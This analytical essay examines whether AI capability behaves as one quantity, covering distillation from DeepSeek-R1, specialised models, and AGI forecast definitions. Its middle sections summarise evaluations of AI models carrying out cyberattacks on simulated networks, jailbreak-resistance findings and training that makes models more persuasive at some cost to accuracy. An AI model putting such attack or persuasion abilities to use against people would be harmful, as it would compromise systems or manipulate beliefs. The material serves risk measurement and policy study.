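Outsiders often see only a teacher's text and not its probabilities, but they can train a student on the text alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes:

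1. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, mostly in mathematics and programming.
2. DeepSeek kept the correct solutions and dropped those that were hard to read, which left about 600,000.
3. It added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions, partly from an older model.
4. It trained six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on all 800,000 samples, using the ordinary next-token objective and no reinforcement learning.

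### Large gains from a little training

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, tried a far smaller version. They took 920 problems from past years of AIME, the mathematics competition, and had R1 solve each one once. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on the solutions, including the 15% or so that were wrong. DeepSeek used the same base model for one of its students, so the results (in %) can go side by side:

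| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | 16.8 | 70.1 | 34.9 |
| With reinforcement learning and no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Distilled on 920 solutions | 61.2 | 93.8 | 60.0 |
| Distilled on 800,000 samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The two groups used slightly different test settings, so small gaps between their results mean little. The gaps between the base model and its students are far too large to be due to the difference in settings.

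Training on 920 mathematics problems raised the score on graduate-level science questions by 25 points. This is close to the single-subject training experiment that would test the causal claim. The gain is some evidence for a shared ability, but a base model has had no training in answering questions. The student may have learned mainly to reason at length before answering, which would help in any subject with hard questions. On AIME, the base model wrote about 1,100 tokens per answer and the student about 14,000, so part of the gain comes from extra inference compute. The base model could already solve 47% of the AIME problems given eight tries at each. Distillation therefore made some existing ability more reliable, though the student's 83% on the same measure suggests it did more than that.

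### Counting the teacher's compute

DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them for three passes takes about $6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.3 \times 10^{10})$, or $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The student's AIME score more than quadrupled, although this extra training would have increased its training compute by just 1.3% even if the base model had been pretrained on only a trillion tokens.

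The missing compute is in the teacher. With a share $s$ of the teacher's pretraining included, a simplified version of the formula that Busbridge and colleagues use is

$$C = 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_G + s \cdot 6N_T D_T$$

- $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the parameters that the student and teacher use for each token.
- $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on, counting every pass.
- $D_G$ is the number of tokens the teacher writes. Writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it.
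- $D_T$ is the number of tokens in the teacher's pretraining.

R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained the model underneath it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *AraReasoner* (2025). That gives:

| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student on the samples | $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Also writing the samples | $2.8 \times 10^{21}$ |
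| Also a sixth of the teacher's pretraining | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Also all of the teacher's pretraining | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

A sixth is the share if DeepSeek's six students split the bill equally. The totals leave out the student's own pretraining, the solutions that DeepSeek threw away, and R1's reinforcement learning, for which DeepSeek published chip-hours instead of FLOP. Even so, the figure varies more than a thousandfold with the choice of what to count. (Laws that set compute thresholds have to make this choice too.)

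Whether to count the teacher's pretraining depends on the question. An estimate of how cheaply a newcomer could copy R1's skills should leave it out, because DeepSeek has already paid for it and published the model, but an estimate of whether training methods have become more efficient should include it. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with up to 12.6 billion parameters and found that if a developer trains a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. Distillation saved compute only when the teacher already existed or had other uses. Their experiments covered pretraining on the teacher's probabilities, so the result may not hold for training on reasoning traces.

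A distilled model's ability has no simple link to compute, even when the teacher's compute is included. In the same experiments, improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. The teacher's size and training length affected the student only through the teacher's loss, which fits the equal-loss hypothesis.

Distillation can appear to save a lot of compute. In an early example from Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. More recently, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b did much better on the MMLU exams than GPT-3, with the same training compute. That comparison covers one benchmark and about five years of other improvements, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from distillation or how evenly the gain spread across abilities. Ho also points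 out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let a developer go beyond them at the largest scale.

### What the student inherits

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, distilled from R1, closed 89% of the gap between its base model and R1 on AIME, but 74% on GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge. If capability were one quantity, the student would have closed about the same proportion of the gap on both.

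Other experiments also suggest that reasoning transfers from teacher to student more easily than facts. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), giving the teacher more weight in training consistently shifted students towards reasoning. Moderate distillation early in pretraining improved factual recall as well. Once a student had learned a lot, distillation somewhat reduced its factual recall, though post-training narrowed or reversed that loss when the teacher was large.

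*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) studies a method in which a student model writes the answers and a teacher model corrects the student's probabilities. The experiment used two teachers that started out identical to the student. One then learned 809 facts that became public in 2026, and the other learned to solve competition mathematics. The student picked up the mathematical skill but not the new facts, probably because a student that has never seen a fact will rarely write anything close enough to it for the teacher to correct.

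Some of a distilled model's reasoning skill may be imitation. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, asked versions of Qwen2.5-32B what medical codes stand for. DeepSeek's distilled version got 37.5% right, compared with 22.1% for the base model, 37.9% for the ordinary chat version and 48.2% for a version trained to reason with reinforcement learning. In 80% of the 40 wrong answers the researchers read from the distilled model, it wrote words such as "wait" but kept its first guess.

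In mathematics, by contrast, Hu and colleagues found that their student model's scores fell but stayed comparable when they blocked it from writing such words, so it must have learned more than phrases. These results can both be right, because a model can check a step in algebra by redoing it, but it is much harder for it to recheck a code it has only partly memorised.

Distillation can sometimes pass on facts. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers that had learned the material of a benchmark passed some of it to students, even when the students saw only sequences of numbers. The gains were modest. When students saw answers in ordinary language, their average score on GPQA rose by 4.8 points to 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that students that picked up new knowledge improved on questions of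 every difficulty, while those that picked up only a way of reasoning improved mainly on questions they could already often answer.

A student model's strengths also depend on its teacher. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025), one teacher's student beat the students of two others on every benchmark, as the single-quantity view would predict, but all of those benchmarks tested reasoning. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) tests students with under a billion parameters on more varied office work. A reasoning teacher's student wrote better summaries than a non-reasoning teacher's, scoring 75.1 to 56.9, but was no more faithful to the source text. A third teacher's student came second of the three on summaries and first at sorting texts into categories.

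Safety and robustness don't follow the reasoning scores either. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models. The distilled models gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts more often (10.5% against 4.9%), but leaked private data less often under one kind of attack (50% against 97%). They also rarely declined to answer questions about events after their training data ended. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) looks at whether models spend more reasoning on problems that take people longer. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the base models and 0.34 for the distilled ones, so on this measure distillation moved the student models further from their teacher, R1.

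A small model's mathematics scores can be a poor guide to its performance in other subjects. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the DeepSeek model scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

### Models built for one field

Some models share almost no abilities with a chatbot. AlphaFold, ESM3 and Evo 2, for example, cannot summarise a contract or hold a conversation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 works with the sequences, shapes and functions of proteins and can propose new ones. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute developed with several partners, does something similar with DNA and can estimate which mutations are likely to be harmful.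 These abilities are useful in medicine but also raise questions about biological risk. General language models can explain what a protein is, but biologists rely on specialised systems to predict protein shapes and the effects of mutations.

The formula $C \approx 6ND$ gives the same training compute whatever the tokens represent. Suppose two developers each train a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, one using web pages and the other using DNA. Both use $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, but neither model can do the other's task. More compute may well make each model better at its own task, but the task can't be identified from the amount of compute alone. Pretraining loss doesn't help either, because a loss of 1 bit per letter of DNA isn't comparable to a loss of 1 bit per English word.

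A general index provides little information about these models. It already tends to underrate specialists, and AlphaFold can't take the language tests at all. If an index builder entered AlphaFold's scores on those tests as zeros, the formula that turns a score $s$ into a capability would fail, since $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ falls without limit as $s$ approaches 0.

Adding a protein test could produce the opposite absurd result. If AlphaFold scored 90% on it, a typical language model scored 1%, and the test's slope were 1, then on that test alone AlphaFold would be 6.8 units ahead, or about 12 years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured.

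A defender of the single-quantity view can reasonably reply that the index is meant for general-purpose models, not for AlphaFold. This keeps the index valid, but it also means that we can infer anything about general capability from a compute figure only if we already know that the developer was training a general model.

### Whether general models absorb narrow skills

Another reply is that specialised models are temporary exceptions, because general models eventually learn to do the same things. This has happened with many language tasks and in mathematics. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a specialised model from August 2024, scored 7.9% on AIME, while R1, a general model, scored 79.8% about five months later.

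R1 is far larger than the specialist, so that comparison is rather unfair. Two of DeepSeek's distilled models make a fairer comparison because they are similar in size and were trained on the same 800,000 samples. One started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and the other from a general 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The specialist scored 55.5% on AIME and the generalist 50.4%. They tied at 49% on science questions, and the generalist was 2 points ahead on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Starting from a mathematics model gave an advantage of only a few points in mathematics after identical post-training, although the base models differed in other ways too.

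But DeepSeek's general models learned mathematics through deliberate training, not as a side effect of becoming more capable. DeepSeek devoted about three quarters of the 800,000 samples to mathematics and programming, where a program can check many of the answers. That looks more like the contingent world, in which each ability takes separate work, even though some of the benefit spread to science.

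A language model can run AlphaFold as a tool to predict protein structures, and the result may be just as good for the user, but the ability belongs to the combined system and not to the language model. A developer could also train a general model directly on protein data. Nothing in principle prevents this from working, but the developer would have to collect the data and decide that proteins were worth the compute. Scores on language benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of when general models will match AlphaFold, and a forecaster would learn more from looking at which developers are training on protein data.

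## Whether dangerous capabilities track general capability

Governments worry in particular that AI systems could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer networks, or change people's political beliefs on a large scale. If these abilities track general capability, a regulator could watch one number and know roughly when to act.

The claim that dangerous capabilities track general capability can mean three things. There is good evidence that models with higher general scores also do better on tests of dangerous abilities, mixed evidence that the two rise at the same pace over time, and poor evidence that a developer can't change one without changing the other.

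### Hazard tests and general scores

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured the correlation between general capability and hazardous knowledge in 26 chat models that are now old. It calculated the first principal component of the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as school mathematics, common sense and medical exams. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and the paper used each model's position on it as its general capability score. It then compared these scores with the models' results on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

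The rank correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (Ren and colleagues print them as negative numbers, because they give a model a higher safety score for getting WMDP questions wrong.)

The 12 ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. If a thirteenth benchmark of the same kind joined them, its expected correlation with their common component would be about

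$$\frac{0.675}{\sqrt{0.675 + (1-0.675)/12}} \approx 0.81$$

where the number under the root is the first component's share of the variation when all the tests correlate equally. So the hazard tests behaved much like three more ordinary exams. That isn't surprising, because they are exams. They test recall in a multiple-choice format, and one of the 12 general benchmarks already covered medicine. The wide range of models, from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, also raised the correlations.

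Other properties that make a model dangerous did not follow the same pattern. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the correlation with general capability was between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick. A general capability score also doesn't show which safeguards a developer has added. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names: Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos, which has looser ones and which approved organisations can apply for.

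Scores from 2026 allow a rough check of whether dangerous capabilities track general capability in current models, using a harder kind of test. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, consists of simulated attacks that a model must carry out from start to finish. The table compares its results with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos 5 is listed with the index score of Fable 5, its counterpart with stricter safeguards.

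| Model | General index | CyScenarioBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 152.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 27 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 162.5 | 36.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 59 |

Across the six models, the cyber scores never fall as the general score rises. An S-shaped curve drawn through the results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra predicts 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35% for Mythos 5, both within two points of the real scores. But it predicts 6% or 7% for the two weakest models, which scored zero. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, so the agreement isn't circular. Six is a small sample, though, and the models come from a period when nearly everything improved.

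### Cyber progress against general progress

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber ability as a time horizon, as METR does for software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) uses a success rate of 80% instead of 50% and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Two models from that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

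Up to February 2026, cyber ability and general capability seem to have risen at about the same rate. Epoch AI's general index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. This looks slower than the exponential growth in cyber ability mostly because the units differ. About 5 points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, slightly faster than AISI's 4.7 months for cyber ability. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data.

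The models released that spring are better evidence of a gap. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and a trend of 14 points a year from that score reaches about 160 in late April 2026. OpenAI's new model was close to this trend, with GPT-5.5 scoring 158.7 and a more expensive version, GPT-5.5 Pro, scoring 161.7. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, less than a point above the trend.

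Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the April version of Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos 5 did modestly better than both. Anthropic's models were therefore well ahead of trend in cyber but close to trend in general capability.

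This method can only detect sudden jumps. Epoch AI scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so if cyber capability had risen twice as fast as general capability for years, it would look the same as if it had kept pace.

Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't tell how far past the trend the model went or whether the trend itself has sped up. The results also depend on how much computation a model may use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate study by Lyptus Research, in which the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model could use ten million tokens instead of two million. At the study's estimated rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals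 about ten months of progress.

### Two abilities inside "cyber"

An attacker has to find a weakness in some software and then build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was a big advance at building exploits. Much of its lead came from benchmarks that supply a known weakness and test whether the model can exploit it. This may be why Mythos 5 seems to do only about as well as its general score would suggest on CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attacks.

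The evidence about finding weaknesses is less clear. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could secure their software, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, widely used and heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

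A single "cyber" score averages abilities that may not improve together. A company worried about attackers would want to know whether AI systems had improved at writing exploits for known flaws, because those exploits shorten the time it has to install updates.

### A sudden jump on a hard test

Whether dangerous capabilities appear to track general capability can depend on how general capability is measured, as GPT-6 Astra's results show. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% for Astra and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the easiest level of a set of real-world security challenges. On the hard level, the rates were 39% and 17%, and neither model solved anything on the top level. Epoch AI's general index puts the two models 6 points apart, about five months of normal progress, whereas Artificial Analysis gave them the same general score. The cyber gains could therefore be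 seen as part of a broad advance under Epoch AI's index, but would look like a separate jump in one field under Artificial Analysis's.

In December, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and hardening. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the range "was solved the first time we used it" and that the pace of progress since April had been "striking".

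The network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and an error in the setup gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. An all-or-nothing result also exaggerates the difference between models, since a model that gets nine tenths of the way counts as a failure. Still, the test shows a limit of general scores that is easy to miss when the correlation is high. A reader who knew beforehand that Astra was 6 points ahead of Sol could have guessed that Astra would do better, but not that the success rate would go from 0% to 100%, because that depends on how hard the test is, which a general score doesn't measure.

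### When developers declared thresholds

AI companies set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and announce when a model has reached one. (What a company then has to do is a separate matter.) These announcements give a rough chronology:

| Date | Model | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | First level for weapons such as biological and chemical ones | Safeguards applied as a precaution |
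| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | Declared reached |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | Second level for biology and chemistry | Judged not reached |

OpenAI assigned its High level in biology about seven months before it did so in cyber. Test results from 2025 fit that order. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of biological and chemical knowledge but could complete only about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks.

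A precautionary decision means that the company could not rule out the ability, so the date partly reflects how cautious the company was and how good its tests were. The seven-month gap therefore doesn't show that the models were seven months ahead in biology. The levels also measure different things, and there is no common scale for comparing them. OpenAI's High level for biology is about giving a novice meaningful help with a known threat, while its High level for cyber is about automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The Critical level for cyber requires a model to find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

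Other companies define their levels differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that each firm sets its own cyber thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them. Outsiders can find it hard to tell what would change that judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the second biology threshold, but complains that the company hasn't made clear what result would have counted as reaching it.

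A single rising quantity would pass an easy threshold before a hard one, so passing thresholds on different dates is not evidence against the single-quantity view. It would count against the view if two equally capable models passed the same two thresholds in opposite orders, but these announcements are too few and too loosely defined to test that.

### Removing one ability

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep language models from learning about biological threats by filtering text on dual-use biology (research that could serve both medicine and weapons) out of the training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. These models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but as well as unfiltered models on tests of general capability.

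O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail after far less training, because they suppress knowledge without removing it.

Because this is an experiment rather than a comparison of finished products, it is the best evidence in this area against the strict causal claim. If one property governed everything, O'Brien and colleagues could not have lowered biology scores without lowering the others. The experiment also explains why the correlations that Ren and colleagues found don't establish that claim. The models in their sample had all trained on broadly similar text, so they learned about pathogens along with everything else. Changing the text could break the correlation.

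O'Brien and colleagues tested this resistance only against attempts to restore the knowledge with little compute. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which one modern AI chip can do in less than a day. A government could use far more. The models were also small, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained.

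Removing cyber ability would probably be much harder. A model learns about particular pathogens from a small and recognisable part of its training text, but breaking into a network requires programming, an understanding of operating systems and persistence over long tasks. Customers pay for all of these skills. Anthropic has said it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack computers, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a developer could not remove much of this ability without making the model a worse programmer.

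### Adding one ability

A developer can also strengthen a dangerous ability without making the model more capable in general. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and measured how far people's opinions moved. Models pretrained with more effective compute were more persuasive, as we would expect if general capability were a single quantity.

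But other methods made more difference. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then used its predictions to choose among candidate replies. This kind of training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Telling a model which strategy to use, such as including a lot of information in its argument, raised it by up to 27%. The persuasion training made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far larger model.

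A regulator who looked only at size or general test scores would have rated those two models far apart. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so the models did not improve in every respect.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the percentages are the largest gains that Hackenburg and colleagues found, not typical ones. Scale still matters, because a developer could apply the same training to a larger model and get both benefits. General capability and persuasiveness are correlated here, but loosely enough that a modest amount of targeted work can overcome a large gap in scale.

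### Whether tools and documents restore a missing skill

One reply to the filtering experiment is that a model with strong enough general reasoning and a search engine will recover any narrow skill that its developer left out. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* partly support this, because the filtered models could use the relevant information when O'Brien and colleagues put it into the prompt. They concluded that filtering needs other safeguards alongside it. A company that runs its own model can add some, for example by controlling which documents the model can reach, but it loses that control once it publishes the model for anyone to download.

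Newer models provide stronger evidence that dangerous capabilities track general capability. According to Help Net Security, the two Astra models received only an objective in the Zero Energy test. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier tests. General models can also do some of the work of specialised biological models. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of the protein shells that carry gene therapies into cells, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted.

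The reply is most convincing when a model can check its own work. Software runs or fails within seconds, so a model that lacks a piece of knowledge can keep trying until something works. In a laboratory, a failure may take days to detect and may have many possible causes. Documents also often leave out how to carry out a step by hand, which is much of what experienced biologists know.

### From test scores to real help

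In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial to measure how much language models help in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks relevant to dual-use biology. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. By then, leading models were already beating experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

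Despite the models' high scores, they did not give novices a clear advantage. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few finished that this comparison could have detected only a very large effect. The results for single tasks are more informative. The group with models did better on four of the five, and Hong and colleagues estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

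This result seems to conflict with the December 2025 announcement in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". Both could be true of different tasks. But the trial had a control group, and people who succeed with a model's help may not know how they would have done without it.

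The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so the result may not hold for their successors. Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 suggests that the gap between apparent and real help has narrowed but not closed. Participants used the model on demanding research scenarios, and Mowshowitz quotes the findings. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered.

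## What a single date for AGI assumes

A forecast such as "AGI by 2030" treats progress in many abilities as one event. Unless every ability reaches the human level at the same time, the date depends on how the forecaster defines AGI. It could mean that a system's first ability has reached that level, that its average ability has, or that all of them have.

### The same trends under three rules

The extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index to four abilities provides some dates to try these rules on. In late August 2026, its builders took the recent trend of the best models on each ability and extended it in a straight line until it crossed the level of each group of people. They left out Legacy QA because nobody had run its main tests on recent models. Six of their ten runs gave these results:

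| Ability | Human level the best models had reached | Next levels |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | All groups | None left |
| Agentic capabilities | Skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Average adults, probably | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |

If one ability is enough, AGI arrived by 2023, because models from that year onwards rank above every group of people in science. If all three abilities must pass the highest level in the table, AGI arrives in mid-2028.

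The average falls somewhere in between. Suppose that ability $i$ rises in a straight line by $r_i$ units a year and reaches the human level at date $t_i$. The average ability then reaches the human level at

$$t = \frac{\sum r_i t_i}{\sum r_i}$$

Abilities that improve faster therefore count for more in the average. With crossing dates of early 2023, mid-2027 and mid-2028, and equal rates of improvement, the average reaches the human level in spring 2026. If science, which crosses first, improves twice as fast as the other two abilities, the average reaches that level in mid-2025. The calculation also assumes that a unit of science equals a unit of fluid intelligence, which nobody has established.

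For some scores that look like averages, the date a model reaches the maximum depends on the last ability to develop. Hendrycks and colleagues cap each of the ten areas in their AGI score, so a model can reach 100 only when its weakest area reaches the level of a well-educated adult.

The crossing dates are very uncertain. Their 95% intervals extend years later, though all end by 2035. In the other four runs, which fit the scores equally well, models are about to pass every group of people on agentic tasks but are still below average adults in fluid intelligence. Some of the 95% intervals in those runs are very wide.

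The human data are also sparse. The top performers have scores on only two benchmarks, the reasoning problems of BIG-Bench Hard and the image tasks of GeoBench, and neither is one of the abstract-puzzle tests that define fluid intelligence. The committees of experts have scores in mathematics, law and finance, but none on long computer tasks. So the estimated dates when AI passes these groups depend heavily on the builders' assumptions about how groups of people rank.

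### Waiting for the last ability

A forecaster who dates AGI by the last ability to reach the human level also has to decide how closely the abilities move together. Suppose three abilities each have a 50% chance of reaching that level by the end of 2028. The chance that all three do is 50% if a single quantity drives them, and 12.5% if they are independent. With ten independent abilities, each would need about a 93% chance of reaching the human level by a given date for all ten to have a 50% chance.

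On the profile view, a demanding kind of AGI should arrive after the typical ability reaches human level. The high correlations between benchmarks are weak evidence against this, because two abilities can improve together for years and still reach human level years apart.

### Definitions behind the forecasts

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person; solve common-sense problems about what a pronoun refers to; reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, an American school exam; and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

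For the general version, the Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio. According to the blog Forecasting AI Futures, the system must also assemble a model of a Ferrari from its parts and score highly on the MMLU exams and a set of programming problems. Both questions exclude a system "cobbled together" from specialised parts, in the wording that Matuschak quotes. The date for each question therefore depends on when a single system gains the last ability on a short list.

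The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
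|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests of language, mathematics and play | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four harder tests, including a manual one | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The Metaculus dates are from late October 2026. The Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. A median of 2050 therefore means an overall chance of roughly 40% that AGI arrives by 2050, so the unconditional median would be later.

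The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, instead tracks one ability. Its "automated coder" is a system that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Such a system might be unable to assemble a toy car or draft a will, so its date could be years earlier than the others even if forecasters agree on the facts.

These definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest. A system that outperforms every lawyer and accountant but can't control a robot arm could meet the Institute's definition and fail the general Metaculus question. A robot that builds the model car and passes the exams could satisfy the Metaculus question without meeting the Institute's definition.

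Different definitions probably explain most of the three-year gap between the two Metaculus questions, since both questions are on the same platform and each has about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters. But forecasts also change quickly when the definition stays fixed. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI moved from June 2033 to a date more than two and a half years earlier. The median for the weak version moved forward by over nine months between June and October 2026.

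A single date also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a prediction market that uses the same criteria as the general Metaculus question, and it shows an expected date in 2036. The two forecasts can differ because Manifold's traders are different people, but also because an expected date is a mean, which a small chance of a very late arrival can make much later. If someone gives an 80% chance to 2030 and a 20% chance to 2060, their median is 2030 and their mean is 2036.

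The gap of nearly 20 years between the general Metaculus question and the expert panel is harder to break down by cause. The panel's much longer list of abilities could account for a large part of it, but the forecasters, the wording and the months when the forecasts were made also differ. Only asking the same people both questions could show how much each difference contributes.

### Time horizons in different fields

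Another way to get a date is to extend METR's time horizon until it reaches, for example, a month of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures the horizon. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes an average of their successful times. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the length of the task:

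$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's time horizon (the value of $t$ at which its chance of success is 50%), $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic curve.

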